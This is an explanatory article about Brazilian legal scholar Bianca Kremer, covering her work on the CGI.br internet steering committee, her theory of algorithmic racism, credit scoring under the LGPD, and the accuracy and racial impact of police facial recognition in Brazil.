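# Bianca Kremer on algorithmic racism and Brazil's AI bill

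## Who Bianca Kremer is and where she works

Bianca Kremer is a Brazilian legal scholar, lawyer and digital rights activist. She works mainly on algorithmic racism, in which automated systems reproduce or strengthen racial inequality, whether or not anyone intends it. She argues that rules for such systems should put race at their centre. She teaches digital law at IDP, a university in Brasília, and has represented civil society on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which has guided how the internet is run in Brazil since 1995.

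Kremer graduated in law from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) in 2013, took a master's degree in constitutional law at the Fluminense Federal University (UFF) in 2016 and completed a doctorate in law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 2021. She was also a visiting researcher at eLaw, the centre for law and digital technologies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. These details come from her candidate profile in *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), an election programme by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of Brazilian digital rights organisations in which she is active. According to the profile, she had by then spent ten years working against racial and gender bias in technology. Her doctoral thesis, on how automated systems can perpetuate or worsen racism and sexism, is the fullest statement of her views.

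The same profile lists her as a *professora titular* at IDP, the Brazilian equivalent of a full professor. An undated profile from Data for Black Lives (D4BL), *Bianca Kremer*, describes her as an assistant professor and project leader who teaches digital rights and the regulation of new technologies to undergraduate and graduate students. D4BL, an American organisation of activists and scientists, made her a fellow for a project on the economic losses that algorithmic racism causes in Brazil.

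### The data protection law and the steering committee

Much of Kremer's writing and speaking about regulation starts from Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), which Congress passed in 2018. The law applies to companies and public bodies, and it requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis for doing so, such as the person's consent or the need to comply with another legal duty. A national data protection agency, the ANPD, interprets the law and can punish breaches. But the LGPD has a large gap, which Kremer pointed out in an interview with Ricci and Torres (2022). It leaves public security and national defence to specific legislation.

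CGI.br sets the guidelines for registering .br domain names and allocating internet addresses in Brazil. It is neither a state agency nor a non-governmental organisation, according to the voters' guide that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) wrote for that year's committee election. A separate non-profit body, NIC.br, manages the money from domain registration. The committee delegated some of its activities to NIC.br in 2005, and NIC.br now carries out the committee's decisions and projects, according to its *Relatório Anual 2025*.

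Beyond domain names, the committee works mostly by recommendation and cannot pass laws or order anyone to block a website. Its opinions have nevertheless influenced legislation. In 2009 it adopted a resolution on net neutrality, the rule that network operators may not favour or slow down traffic for commercial or political reasons, which is now part of Brazilian law. In its guide, the coalition also credits the committee's list of ten principles for the internet with shaping the first draft of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's basic internet statute of 2014. The coalition campaigns for seats on the committee and has an interest in presenting it as important, but it acknowledges that activists, deputies and businesses shaped the statute too.

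The committee has 21 seats. Business holds four, civil society (the "third sector" in Brazilian usage) another four, and the scientific and technological community three. The coalition assigns the remaining ten to government, although one belongs to Demi Getschko, whom the committee's minutes list as an internet expert rather than a ministry delegate. Members are unpaid. They try to reach consensus before they vote, which slows the committee and gives a minority of four more room for influence than its share of seats suggests.

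Until 2003 the federal government appointed every member. Since then each sector outside government has chosen its own members for three-year terms, through an electoral college of organisations. Individual citizens have no vote. To join the civil society college in 2026, an organisation had to have existed legally for at least two years, represent people across the country or at least one state, and prove some activity connected with the internet. Its directors' attendance at three relevant events or courses within three years could satisfy the last condition. It also had to supply ten separate items of paperwork. Each admitted organisation votes for one candidate, and the ballot is not secret. The four candidates with the most votes become full members, and the next four become their alternates.

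### From critic to councillor

Kremer's first recorded comments on the committee were critical. In December 2022, she told Ricci and Torres that internet governance in Brazil did little to secure the interests of the whole population, and she described the committee as mostly white men over 50. She said its only three women, Tanara Lauschner, Bia Barbosa and Laura Tresca, were all white. She also said that others silenced them in meetings and played down what they said when the debate turned to gender, or even to race and class, in access to the internet.

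Kremer told her interviewers that the debate on internet governance had to take race into account in practice as well as in theory, by finding out what riverside, Black, Indigenous and *quilombola* communities need. (Quilombolas are descended from communities founded by people who escaped slavery.) She said these groups have the least access to the internet, or to a good connection. She also questioned how far a governance system that developed around large American companies could protect anyone's rights against those companies, and asked whether Brazilians were actors in it or merely labour.

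The picture is less bleak than the one Kremer drew. According to the coalition's 2026 guide, the committee had four women in the term that began in 2020, a record at the time, and six after President Lula's government changed the official representatives in 2023. The guide also reports that the women from civil society and academia pressed the committee into creating a working group on diversity, which later published several collections of articles on gender, race and internet governance. Kremer was not yet a member when she spoke of silencing, and she cited no specific incident. The working group does not refute her account, since people can win one and still be ignored in the main meeting.

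In November 2023 the coalition put forward Kremer and two others for the civil society seats: Barbosa, who was seeking a second term, and Rodolfo Avelino, who teaches at the São Paulo college Insper. All three pledged to support the coalition's platform. One of its eleven sections, on the make-up of the committee, asked for a quota of at least 30% for women and Black people, with criteria of gender, race and region that would also apply to government appointees. These demands were the coalition's and not in Kremer's own words, but they directly concern what she had complained about eleven months earlier.

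All three went on to sit on the committee. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 24 de abril de 2026* (2026), the minutes of its April meeting, lists them as civil society councillors alongside Percival Henriques. Six of the twenty councillors who took part were women, and a woman, Renata Mielli, was coordinator. The share of women among those taking part had reached 30% without any quota. The minutes give only names and sectors, so they do not show how far the racial make-up has changed.

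### Her work on the committee

Most of what Kremer does at CGI.br has no direct connection with race. The minutes of 2026 show a lawyer at work on other people's drafts, usually looking for the phrase that somebody could later misuse. (Committee staff summarise the speeches and do not transcribe them, so the exact words are rarely hers.)

In April the committee discussed the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children and adolescents online. Its article 12 places duties on operating systems. The law had alarmed developers of free software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and pass on. Many free operating systems lack the technical means to check a user's age, and some projects had announced that they would stop serving Brazil. A petition to the Senate against the law had more than 32,000 signatures.

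Several councillors wanted CGI.br to mediate between the developers and the ANPD, which is also responsible for applying this law. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, had suggested this before Kremer spoke. Kremer added that Article 12 itself requires proportionality, so the committee could urge the agency to spell out what that meant for free systems, without asking Congress to reopen a law that had only just come into force. The agency had recently set up a department to regulate the ECA Digital, and she said any contribution would have to reach it by June or July, perhaps through a task force. Evangelista and Barbosa both took up her point about proportionality, and the head of the committee's technical staff agreed with her timetable.

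The committee then held a public session with the agency and the free software community at its annual Internet Forum. In June, the committee approved a public note that called for treating different kinds of operating system differently, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026). Evangelista thought the agency had taken the concern into account by then. This was a group effort, and Kremer contributed by finding a way to meet the developers' objection within the existing text.

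Kremer made her most substantial intervention at that June meeting. The committee was preparing advice to the ANPD on the same law, and part of the draft dealt with "age signals", the information about a user's age that app stores pass on to other services. The draft recommended that the agency confirm that stores could share these signals under the LGPD's legal basis of compliance with a legal duty. Kremer objected that nobody had yet settled which data about children the stores would collect, and that if CGI.br endorsed that basis without qualification, companies could treat the endorsement as technical approval and share children's data for marketing. She proposed referring to legal bases that serve the best interests of the child and asking for more transparency about which data companies use.

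A councillor from the Ministry of Communications asked Kremer to explain, and she described what a legal basis is and how a company might use one as a pretext. Barbosa raised the opposite risk, that companies could say the LGPD prevented them from obeying the child protection law if the advice leaned too heavily on consent. Barbosa suggested mentioning that the LGPD offers several possible bases and recommending whichever best protects the child, which kept Kremer's principle without giving companies that excuse. The committee agreed to address the misuse of age signals in the final text. The exchange is typical of how Kremer reads a rule. She asks what a company with a commercial motive could do with it, even if it was written in good faith.

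She made smaller corrections to a technical note on the blocking of websites and apps. The draft described blocking as a last resort, and she preferred "exceptional measure", or even "most exceptional". She also reminded her colleagues that blocks can result from administrative penalties as well as court orders. The committee unanimously approved the note with changes that included her suggestions.

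The discussion of access to the committee itself came closer to her 2022 criticism. At the April meeting, the councillors argued over how to treat organisations that register for the election in the wrong sector. In the previous election, such an organisation had lost its place with no chance to correct the mistake. The legal staff proposed allowing a correction. Several councillors were wary because an organisation might wait to see who else had registered, then move to the sector with the weakest competition. Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, thought the error was the organisation's own and not grounds for an appeal.

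Kremer sided with the newcomers. She asked the electoral commission to explain any reclassification to the organisation concerned before settling the list of voters. She noted that the decree governing CGI.br dates from 2003, and that a later Brazilian law on civil society organisations has its own definitions and allows a non-profit to pay its staff. She also rejected the suspicion of bad faith, at least for her own sector. She said civil society organisations earn nothing by taking part, and for many of them the election is their first contact with the committee. If CGI.br wanted to become better known, it should expect unfamiliar organisations to try to join. Her argument does not fully answer the worry about tactical switching, since an unpaid seat can still be worth having. The meeting ended without a decision on the wording.

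Kremer spoke briefly about diversity at the June meeting, during a discussion of bias in the selection of research groups for a programme on AI and the web. She praised Henriques for including diversity criteria and said the committee should solve the problem within the selection itself. Barbosa made this case more fully, arguing that adding places for those left out does not remove the privileges of those already chosen.

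Kremer's term on the CGI.br committee runs to the end of 2026. The government published the rules for electing the next members in June, as Bucco (2026) reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br*. The vote was scheduled for 9 to 13 November, and the winners were to be announced on 19 November. The committee wanted the formal appointments made in December, before the old term expired, because it feared that the presidential election would delay them. Kremer's membership is on record up to the meeting of 19 June, and any further term depends on the November vote. The coalition's 2023 platform proposed a limit of two terms for each civil society member, which would allow her one more.

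## How she explains racism in algorithms and in law

In her doctoral thesis, Kremer doubts that law can do anything effective about racial bias in technology. (Libraries list the thesis under her last surname, as Corrêa (2021), *Direito e Tecnologia em Pespectiva Amefricana*, or "Law and technology in Amefrican perspective".) In her view, engineers and lawyers both make the mistake of working with an imaginary person who has no race, and the results suit white people. She noticed the problem while reading legal scholars on machine learning, who discussed its effects on Brazilians in general without directly treating race as a variable.

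### From the model to the market

Drawing on the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, Kremer argues that every model simplifies the world. She adds that more computing power does not remove the need to choose what goes into a model. People define the problem, collect the data and often label the examples from which the system learns. One of her examples is Google's photo service, which labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015. By 2018 the company had responded by removing gorillas from what the system could recognise.

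A machine learning system finds patterns in examples and uses them to classify or predict. If the examples come from an unequal society, it will pick up the inequality too. Kremer cites Fernanda Carrera, who examined almost 800 search results from three online image banks. Black men made up 2.78% of the results for "boss" and Black women 2.02%. The results for "secretary" were almost all women, and the share of Black women was much higher than for "boss". Carrera's figures describe stock photographs and their tags, so they are not evidence about any particular AI system. But a developer who used these pictures as training data would pass their association of jobs with race and gender on to the system.

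Commercial incentives make this worse. Kremer told Ricci and Torres that platforms make their money from advertising and exclude people whose bodies do not promise much revenue. On this point, her thesis relies on the American researcher Safiya Noble. In 2010 Noble typed "black girls" into Google while looking for things that might interest her nieces, and the first result was a pornographic site. After Google later changed its ranking, pornography no longer topped the results for that search, but it still did for searches about Latina and Asian women. Outsiders could not tell what had changed, because Google keeps its ranking formula secret.

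Her evidence on social media is weaker. In October 2020 Sá Allebar, a Black Brazilian influencer, posted photographs of white models on her Instagram account and measured a 6,000% increase in reach. Other influencers repeated the experiment and described similar results. These results justify investigation, but such tests cannot separate the effect of the models' skin colour from everything else that differed between the posts.

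Kremer also disagrees with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who thought race was unlikely to be the basis of any new hierarchy. She invites readers to compare the skin colour of delivery workers with that of the executives who run the apps.

### Why people call it an error

Kremer thinks the reputation of statistics for impartiality shields the companies and public bodies that build these systems from responsibility. To explain why the belief in neutrality is so strong in Brazil, she turns to Lélia Gonzalez, a Black Brazilian thinker who wrote in the 1980s. Gonzalez distinguished open racism, such as apartheid in South Africa, from the disguised racism of Latin America. She argued that Brazil did not need formal segregation because the rigid hierarchy it inherited from Portugal already kept white people on top. Brazilians could then celebrate racial mixture and describe their country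 as a racial democracy.

Gonzalez called this "racism by denial" (*racismo por denegação*) because it persists through the denial that it exists. She borrowed the idea from Freud, who described how a person can express a repressed wish while disowning it. Kremer extends the concept to technology. When a system treats Black people badly, its makers usually admit to a technical fault without mentioning race. For example, the photo app FaceApp offered a "hot" filter that lightened users' skin. The company apologised and blamed a side effect of its neural network. Because this kind of racism is disguised, Kremer does not require it to be intentional.

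One can object to the psychoanalytic language, since a company has no unconscious, but Kremer's practical point does not depend on it. A firm that treats every case as an isolated fault will fix it after a complaint but has little reason to look for the next one. Kremer describes this habit as developing first, releasing next and correcting later, only if really necessary. Some failures are ordinary technical faults, though, and a regulator would need evidence of a pattern, such as different error rates for different groups, to distinguish them from racism.

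Kremer keeps the word "bias" because specialists already use it to denounce the harm that technology does, and because she wants to fight over the meaning of such words from a Black perspective. She grants that it can sound like mere opinion. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein criticise it in their book *Data Feminism* as one of several terms, including "ethics" and "transparency", that can help to preserve existing power. Kremer also warns against reducing the whole problem to "system error" or "algorithmic bias". She uses "bias" to describe what a system does, and looks for the cause in society.

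### The person the law has in mind

In modern law, everyone is a legal subject, someone who can hold rights and duties, whatever their race. Most lawyers consider this an achievement. Kremer thinks it repeats the engineers' mistake, because if the law describes a person without mentioning race in a country where white people are the unspoken norm, judges and scholars will picture a white person.

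She explains how this happens with an idea from the psychologist Maria Aparecida Bento. Bento's "narcissistic pact" is an unconscious alliance among white people, who take themselves as the standard of humanity, deny that there is a racial problem and keep Black people out of positions of power. According to Kremer, the pact works in law when legislators write a law that assumes a universal subject, and judges and scholars then interpret it as if it were neutral. Formal equality hides the fact that they have white people in mind.

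Kremer combines this with a distinction from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique. Fanon divided colonial society into a zone of being, where people are treated as fully human, and a zone of non-being, where they are not. People in the zone of being can settle conflicts through law. In the zone of non-being, violence is the norm and people have little influence over what the law protects.

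Her best evidence for this is the history of Brazilian private law. The Philippine Ordinances, a Portuguese code of 1603 that included rules on slavery, remained a source of that law until the country's first Civil Code took effect in 1917. The typical legal subject in this tradition was a property owner. Enslaved people had no legal personality and were themselves property. Kremer accepts that the 1988 Constitution changed a great deal by putting human dignity above property, but argues that courts and officials still often favour property, for instance when they treat housing activists as criminals.

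This history shows that the universal subject was once far from universal, but not that a 2018 law fails Black people. Here Kremer follows the jurist Thula Pires, who argues that such failures do not make the law ineffective, because it works well for the white people it takes as its standard. This general claim is hard to test because a defender could count both a law's successes and its failures as evidence for the claim. Testing it would require finding out whom a particular rule actually protects. Kremer still calls law an important field of struggle.

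### Credit scoring

Kremer is more concrete about credit scoring. A credit score is a number, usually between 1 and 1,000, that estimates how likely a person is to repay. Private credit bureaux calculate it, each with its own formula, and sell it to banks and shops. Until 2011 they mainly used negative records such as unpaid debts and bounced cheques. A law that year created the *cadastro positivo*, a register of on-time payments, but consumers had to opt in and only about 15 million did. In 2019 Congress made enrolment automatic, unless they opt out, for people with a loan or an account for a service such as electricity or a telephone. The change was meant to bring the register to 120 million people.

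Besides payment history, the bureaux use categories of their own, such as "lifestyle" and "social class", without explaining how they calculate them. In 2010 the bureau Serasa launched Mosaic, which combined its own records with the census and the national household survey to divide Brazilians into 39 segments. These were arranged in ten groups with names like "rich, sophisticated and influential" and "ageing in the periphery", which in Brazil means the poor outskirts of a city. Serasa sells Mosaic, in principle, for marketing, but outsiders cannot tell whether its categories affect credit scores. During the pandemic in 2020, Serasa and its competitor Boa Vista introduced indicators of economic vulnerability. Boa Vista's took into account employment and where a person lived.

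An address can stand in for race even if nobody records race. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a loan, and that 60 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones live in a district where many people have defaulted. If the lender rejects everyone from that district and approves everyone else, it will approve 40 Black and 80 white applicants. Kremer has this mechanism in mind when she points to the concentration of Black Brazilians on the outskirts of cities. Employment data can also stand in for race. According to the official statistics she cites, Black people make up 56.2% of the population but hold 29.9% of management jobs.

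Some of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kremer compares them to a careful teenage driver who pays a high insurance premium because other teenagers have accidents. The bureau generalises from the group and gives the individual no chance to show that the generalisation is wrong. O'Neil reports that almost half of American employers check credit reports when they hire, so a bad score can also keep someone from getting a job that would have improved it. Kremer notes that Brazil treats such checks as discriminatory.

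She concludes that the new register is more of a burden than a benefit for marginalised people. Its supporters argue that it widens access to credit and reduces banks' margins, and their case is stronger than she allows. A woman who has never had a loan but always pays her electricity bill now has more to show a bank. Kremer's chapter on credit does not compare scores and approvals by race, which would be needed to tell whether the burden or the benefit is larger. She blames the bureaux for their secrecy and quotes the scholar Molefi Asante's remark that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The secrecy is a good explanation for the missing figures, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

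### What the data protection law can do

The LGPD prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. A credit bureau could argue that its only purpose is to predict who will repay, so this prohibition is most useful against unequal scoring if courts and the ANPD look at results as well as purposes.

The law also lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including those about their credit profile. This helps someone whose file contains a mistake. It does much less for someone whose data are correct but whose address lowers their score, because the bureau can run the same formula again and get the same result. An applicant also cannot tell from a single score how the formula treats Black people as a group.

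Kremer focuses on the related right to an explanation. In her thesis she objects that the LGPD protects this right without securing the conditions people need to exercise it. The bureaux treat their formulas as trade secrets. She cites the researcher Rafael Zanatta, who argues that secrecy does not cancel a consumer's other rights, such as the right to see and correct personal data. He also thinks people are entitled to know which factors weighed most in their score. Kremer says that in practice they still do not learn the criteria or the weights.

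Under the LGPD, if a company refuses to explain an automated decision because of trade secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. This partial answer deserves more attention, since an agency can compare thousands of scores, which no individual applicant can do. But the agency needs to know or at least estimate the race of the people concerned, and the LGPD classes racial origin as sensitive data that require special protection. Privacy techniques do not solve the problem either. Even if a developer removes every name from the training data, the model will still learn that people from a certain district default more often.

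### Racial recentring

Kremer looks for an alternative in Gonzalez's concept of amefricanity (*amefricanidade*), Black and Indigenous peoples' shared experience of oppression and resistance in the Americas. Gonzalez included Indigenous people because they had lived there long before colonisation and suffered under the same domination. Kremer uses the concept as a starting point for legal thinking. She wants lawyers to begin with what Black people experience and then ask what the law should protect.

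This is closely connected to how she understands autonomy. In private law, autonomy is a person's power to regulate their own affairs, for example by making a contract. Kremer adds a definition from the psychoanalyst Neusa Santos Souza, who held that one way to exercise autonomy is to have a discourse about oneself. Gonzalez had compared the position of Black Brazilians to that of a small child whom adults talk about in the third person. Kremer fears that automated systems will make this worse. A credit score, for example, is a judgement about a person in terms that somebody else has chosen.

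Kremer proposes racial recentring (*recentramento racial*), which would put race, and Black people's own account of their experience, at the centre of rules for algorithms. As background, she describes how the state can regulate algorithms and how algorithms can also regulate people, as a credit score does when it rewards some habits and punishes others. She argues that companies already govern by algorithm, while the law protects their secrets.

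Kremer does not reject the usual remedies of transparency, accountability and technical safeguards, but she thinks they will remain empty principles if the people who write them ignore race. Transparency can show how a bureau calculates a score, but not who decided what a trustworthy customer looks like or whether Black people had any say in it. She is equally wary of ethics committees. She cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and complained that it had four ethicists among some fifty members. He accused industry of organising ethical debates to delay regulation. Kremer also considers diversity programmes insufficient, because a company can hire more Black staff without changing who holds power.

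She wants developers to consider the circumstances of people who are not white when they choose data and design models. She also wants them to monitor the system for racial equity for as long as it runs, and to plan measures to compensate for inequality in the data. A credit bureau that followed this advice would have to test how an address affects its score, compare the results by race and consult Black borrowers about what counts as reliability. It might decide to drop the address even if this made its predictions slightly worse.

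A regulator could make the testing and monitoring mandatory fairly easily, but the central principle, "Put race at the centre", is harder to apply. It gives no standard for how large a difference in approval rates is acceptable, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it. It also leaves open who speaks for Black people when they disagree with one another, as any large population will. The principle is more useful for deciding how to write a rule and whom to consult than for deciding an individual case.

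One could object that the statistical concept of fairness already covers all this. Kremer defines a fair algorithm as one whose results do not depend on sensitive variables such as race, and she objects that hiding these variables can preserve a false neutrality. The example of the 200 loan applicants shows that she is right about hiding them, but her objection does not refute the definition. The lender never sees anyone's race, yet approves 40% of Black and 80% of white applicants, so the results depend on race. The two approaches agree here, because a statistician would need racial data to measure these results and call the system unfair.

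They differ over what comes before and after the measurement. A lender could approve equal shares of both groups, which would look fair, and still leave Black customers worse off by selling them loans they cannot afford. Kremer's approach gives a reason to question the product and to ask how one group came to have lower incomes and live in worse neighborhoods. It still needs statistics, because without them nobody could tell whether a reform had worked.

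Kremer draws heavily on Tarcízio Silva, a Brazilian researcher who defines algorithmic racism in terms of the opacity and ignorance that help to reproduce inequality. She adopts his idea of a double opacity, in which dominant ways of talking hide both the social side of technology and the importance of race. In his 2019 conference paper *Racismo Algorítmico em Plataformas Digitais*, Silva classifies many cases of algorithmic discrimination as microaggressions, a term the psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced for subtle but incessant racial insults. "Micro" refers to how common and local they are, and indicates little about how much harm they do. Silva's list of types includes assuming that a Black person is a criminal and denying that racism exists. Like Kremer, he does not require intent.

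Silva's categories work well for an offensive search result or a camera that fails to detect a dark-skinned face. They are less suited to a refused loan, where the main harm is financial and the applicant may never learn the reason. Kremer's legal approach is more useful there because it raises questions about secrecy, evidence and the right to challenge a decision.

### The cost to the economy

In her later project for D4BL, Kremer shifts her focus from how algorithmic racism harms individuals to how it harms Brazil as a whole. She is collecting socioeconomic data and indicators of loss, particularly in platform work and the data-driven economy. She hypothesizes that machine learning helps shut Black people out of decisions, and that this exclusion holds back the country's productivity and technical capacity.

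The idea has roots in Kremer's thesis, where she follows the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. He argued that after abolition Brazil's elite preferred to bring in immigrants rather than pay wages to the people it had enslaved, and had little interest in building a domestic market. On this view, racism made the country poorer as well as more unequal. If Kremer can show that something similar is happening now, she will have an argument to put to ministries and companies that care more about growth than discrimination.

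A causal link between racism in new technologies and Brazil's underdevelopment will be difficult to prove. D4BL describes Kremer's aim as uncovering a correlation between the two, but a correlation would not show which causes which. Poor regions may have both weak technology and discriminatory systems for reasons unrelated to algorithms. To quantify the damage that algorithms do, Kremer would have to separate it from the much older damage done by keeping Black Brazilians out of good schools and jobs.

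## Facial recognition in Brazilian policing

A wrong match by a police camera can get someone arrested. In her thesis, Kremer treats facial recognition as the most significant tool in a wider culture of surveillance that affects Black Brazilians most. Police in Brazil made their first arrest using facial recognition on 5 March 2019, when cameras at the Salvador Carnival flagged a 19-year-old man. The state government celebrated the arrest, Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo wrote in Brasil de Fato (2019).

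### From camera to police stop

Police use facial identification, which compares a face with many stored images. Verification, used for tasks such as unlocking a phone, compares it with only one. Identification software finds a face in video and turns it into numbers. It then compares these with the numbers for each face on a watchlist, often of people with open arrest warrants, and scores how similar each pair is. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an operator, who can send officers to stop the person and check their documents.

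Any of these steps can go wrong. Pablo Nunes, a political scientist at the security research centre CESeC in Rio de Janeiro, pointed out in the same article that a face varies much more than a fingerprint, because people age, yawn and blink. The watchlist may be out of date, or an officer may treat an alert as proof. Lowering the match threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

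Large crowds make this worse. Suppose cameras at a festival scan a million people once each, and 200 of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will produce 180 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 85% of alerts will point to the wrong person. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.9% of people who are not on the list. If the police raise the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only one person in 10,000 but recognises only 70% of those on the list, they will get 140 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, and the system will miss 60 wanted people.

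The 2019 Micareta, an out-of-season carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, gave a similar result in practice. Cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people and generated 903 alerts, and police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests. The AI Incident Database gives a hit rate of 3.6%, which seems to come from adding the warrants to the arrests. Police probably made the arrests while serving the warrants, in which case the rate was 2%. Some of the other alerts may also have been correct, since officers may have failed to reach some people in the crowd.

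### From the slave market to the command centre

Kremer's thesis places these cameras in a history of surveillance that goes back to slavery. Brazil received more than 4.9 million enslaved Africans, and the surveillance of their bodies began when they were sold, as buyers weighed, measured and prodded them naked in public. On the plantations, far from any court, slave owners kept control through violence.

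Free Black people threatened this arrangement because no owner controlled their movements. Kremer follows the legal scholars Ana Flauzina and Ana Carolina Mattoso, who argue that the state took over this control by making vagrancy a crime, in the Criminal Code of 1830 and again in the Penal Code of 1890. The elite feared Black gatherings, festivals and religious practice. After abolition in 1888, employers turned to immigrants, leaving many Black people without regular jobs, and the police could punish them for it.

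For the 2014 World Cup, the federal government built a national system to coordinate police, armed forces and civil defence, with a command centre in each of the 12 host cities and another in Brasília. It later extended the centres to every state capital. Drawing on the sociologist Bruno Cardoso, Kremer argues that the system brought military methods into everyday policing and gave the technology companies that ran it a place inside the state. She considers the centres a precondition for the spread of facial recognition. She adds that the new model of policing first affected Black and Indigenous people, during the army's occupation of the Maré favelas and the eviction of the Indigenous community at Aldeia Maracanã in Rio.

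This history helps explain why a new police tool is likely to be used against the people police already watch, but it is less useful for predicting where the cameras will go. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that the cameras in Rio were in Copacabana and around the Maracanã stadium, and that those in Salvador were in metro and bus stations. These are busy places rather than poor outskirts. If the system disproportionately affects Black people there, the watchlist is a more likely reason than the choice of neighbourhood.

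Kremer also raises a concern about dependence, since Brazil buys much of this technology abroad. She cites the Black Brazilian intellectual and activist Abdias Nascimento, who warned that technological "aid" would strengthen foreign capital at the expense of a country's knowledge of itself.

### The wrong person

In July 2019, on the second day of a facial recognition trial in Copacabana, Rio's police stopped a woman whom the system had matched with a wanted criminal. Days later it emerged that the real suspect had already been in prison for four years. Kremer takes this as a sign of a badly outdated database. The software had also failed, by confusing two faces. Better software would have spared this woman, but the prisoner would have stayed on the wanted list, and the system could still have matched somebody else to that entry.

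Kremer also cites a case in Salvador, where a mother said a police officer had put a gun to her son's head after a false match. The AI Incident Database describes another young Black man in the city, whom cameras followed through 15 metro stations before police stopped him. Officers released him when they saw he was the wrong man. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil liberties organisations, reports that police in Aracaju stopped a Black woman three times at one festival in 2024. She was so frightened that she wet herself, and the police took her away although she was innocent.

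Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports that a study by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office found 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025, and that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a wrong identification. These findings are hard to reconcile unless most mistakes never become public or the second finding covers only a small set of stops. The authorities could clarify this, but most agencies gave no information when researchers asked about false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*.

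Kremer uses the São Paulo metro as an example of secrecy before a system was running. In 2019 the metro company decided to install cameras with facial recognition to find suspects, fugitives and missing people. The contract was worth 58 million reais, and the system would affect an average of 3.5 million passengers a day. Several rights and consumer organisations went to court to find out which database the system would use and how it would protect passengers' privacy. They had reason to be suspicious, because a private operator on another line had installed cameras to read passengers' emotions for advertising, and a court ordered it to stop in 2018.

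The choice of database matters even if the cameras make no mistakes. In VICE's *Brazil's biggest metro could get facial recognition cameras that reinforce racist policing*, Estela Waksberg Guerrini, a public defender in São Paulo, explained that police have historically pursued Black people more actively, so a database built from police records will contain more of their faces and the cameras will pick out more of them.

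### What the 90.5% means

Kremer's best-known statistic on the subject is that 90.5% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black. The figure comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that Nunes helped to coordinate. State governments would not release their data, so the researchers collected reports from the press and official police channels. They found 151 arrests between March and October 2019, with 51.7% in Bahia, 37.1% in Rio de Janeiro, and the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba.

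That makes four states, although Kremer's thesis refers to five. She may have confused the arrests with the network's general monitoring of violence, which covered five states and is the subject of *Letalidade da polícia do Rio é 10 vezes maior* (Ramos, Nunes and Paiva, 2019).

The researchers had information about race in only 42 of the 151 cases, according to Lemos's *Considerations on the Right to Non-Discrimination and the Use of Facial Recognition*, so the figure of more than 90% represents 38 Black people out of 42, with the other four white. The researchers counted cases in which a report gave the person's race or there were pictures of the person, and police and newspapers do not choose at random whose picture to publish. Without any assumption about the other 109 cases, the true share of Black people could be anywhere between 25% and 97%. A later count for the whole of 2019 found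 184 arrests, and more than 90% of those arrested were again Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. This makes the original figure more credible, though the two counts overlap.

Black people are just over half of Brazil's population, but their share is much higher in Bahia, where more than half of the arrests took place. A fair comparison would set the racial makeup of those arrested against that of the people who passed the cameras, or of people arrested on similar warrants without cameras.

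Even a perfect count of arrests would not give the system's false-match rate, because most people arrested after a match were presumably the people the police wanted. Calculating that rate for Black people would require knowing the number of Black people not on the police's list whom the cameras scanned, and how many of them the system flagged.

Suppose that half the crowd at the hypothetical festival is Black, that 90% of the people on the watchlist are Black, and that the software works equally well on everyone. Of the 180 people correctly identified and arrested, 162 will be Black, and the 1,000 false alerts will fall almost equally on Black and white visitors. Now suppose that the software gets worse at telling Black faces apart, so that 750 of the false alerts are for Black visitors and 250 are for white visitors. If officers check documents and release everyone they stopped by mistake,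 90% of those arrested will still be Black, even though Black visitors are now three times as likely as white visitors to be wrongly stopped.

Lemos concludes that the Brazilian data cannot show that police use the technology in a discriminatory way, but that they justify concern. Kremer goes further and argues that the technology worsens the mass imprisonment of Black people. The arrest data support this argument better than they support her argument about accuracy. Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24% of the arrests, and Nunes said that nearly all the trafficking cases involved small-scale dealers. He thinks the technology speeds up a penal system that already punished Black people more than white people. Proving that it also increases the number of people in prison would require knowing how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway.

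### Why systems make more mistakes with Black faces

In the December 2022 interview with Ricci and Torres, Kremer said that facial recognition makes more mistakes on Black faces because white people build it. Good evidence supports the difference in accuracy, but her explanation is too simple.

Lemos reviews two older experiments, including a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified people's gender. All three did worse on darker faces, by 11.8 to 19.2 percentage points, and worst on darker-skinned women. Because the test was of gender classification, these figures don't measure how often police searches produce false matches.

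In 2011, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms from Western and East Asian developers on pairs of faces. In one test, both groups did about equally well on white faces, but on East Asian faces the East Asian algorithms scored 0.75 out of 1 and the Western ones between 0.5 and 0.55. So it seems to matter where people build a system. Lemos connects the gap to the variety of faces in the training data, which would explain it without reference to the developers' race.

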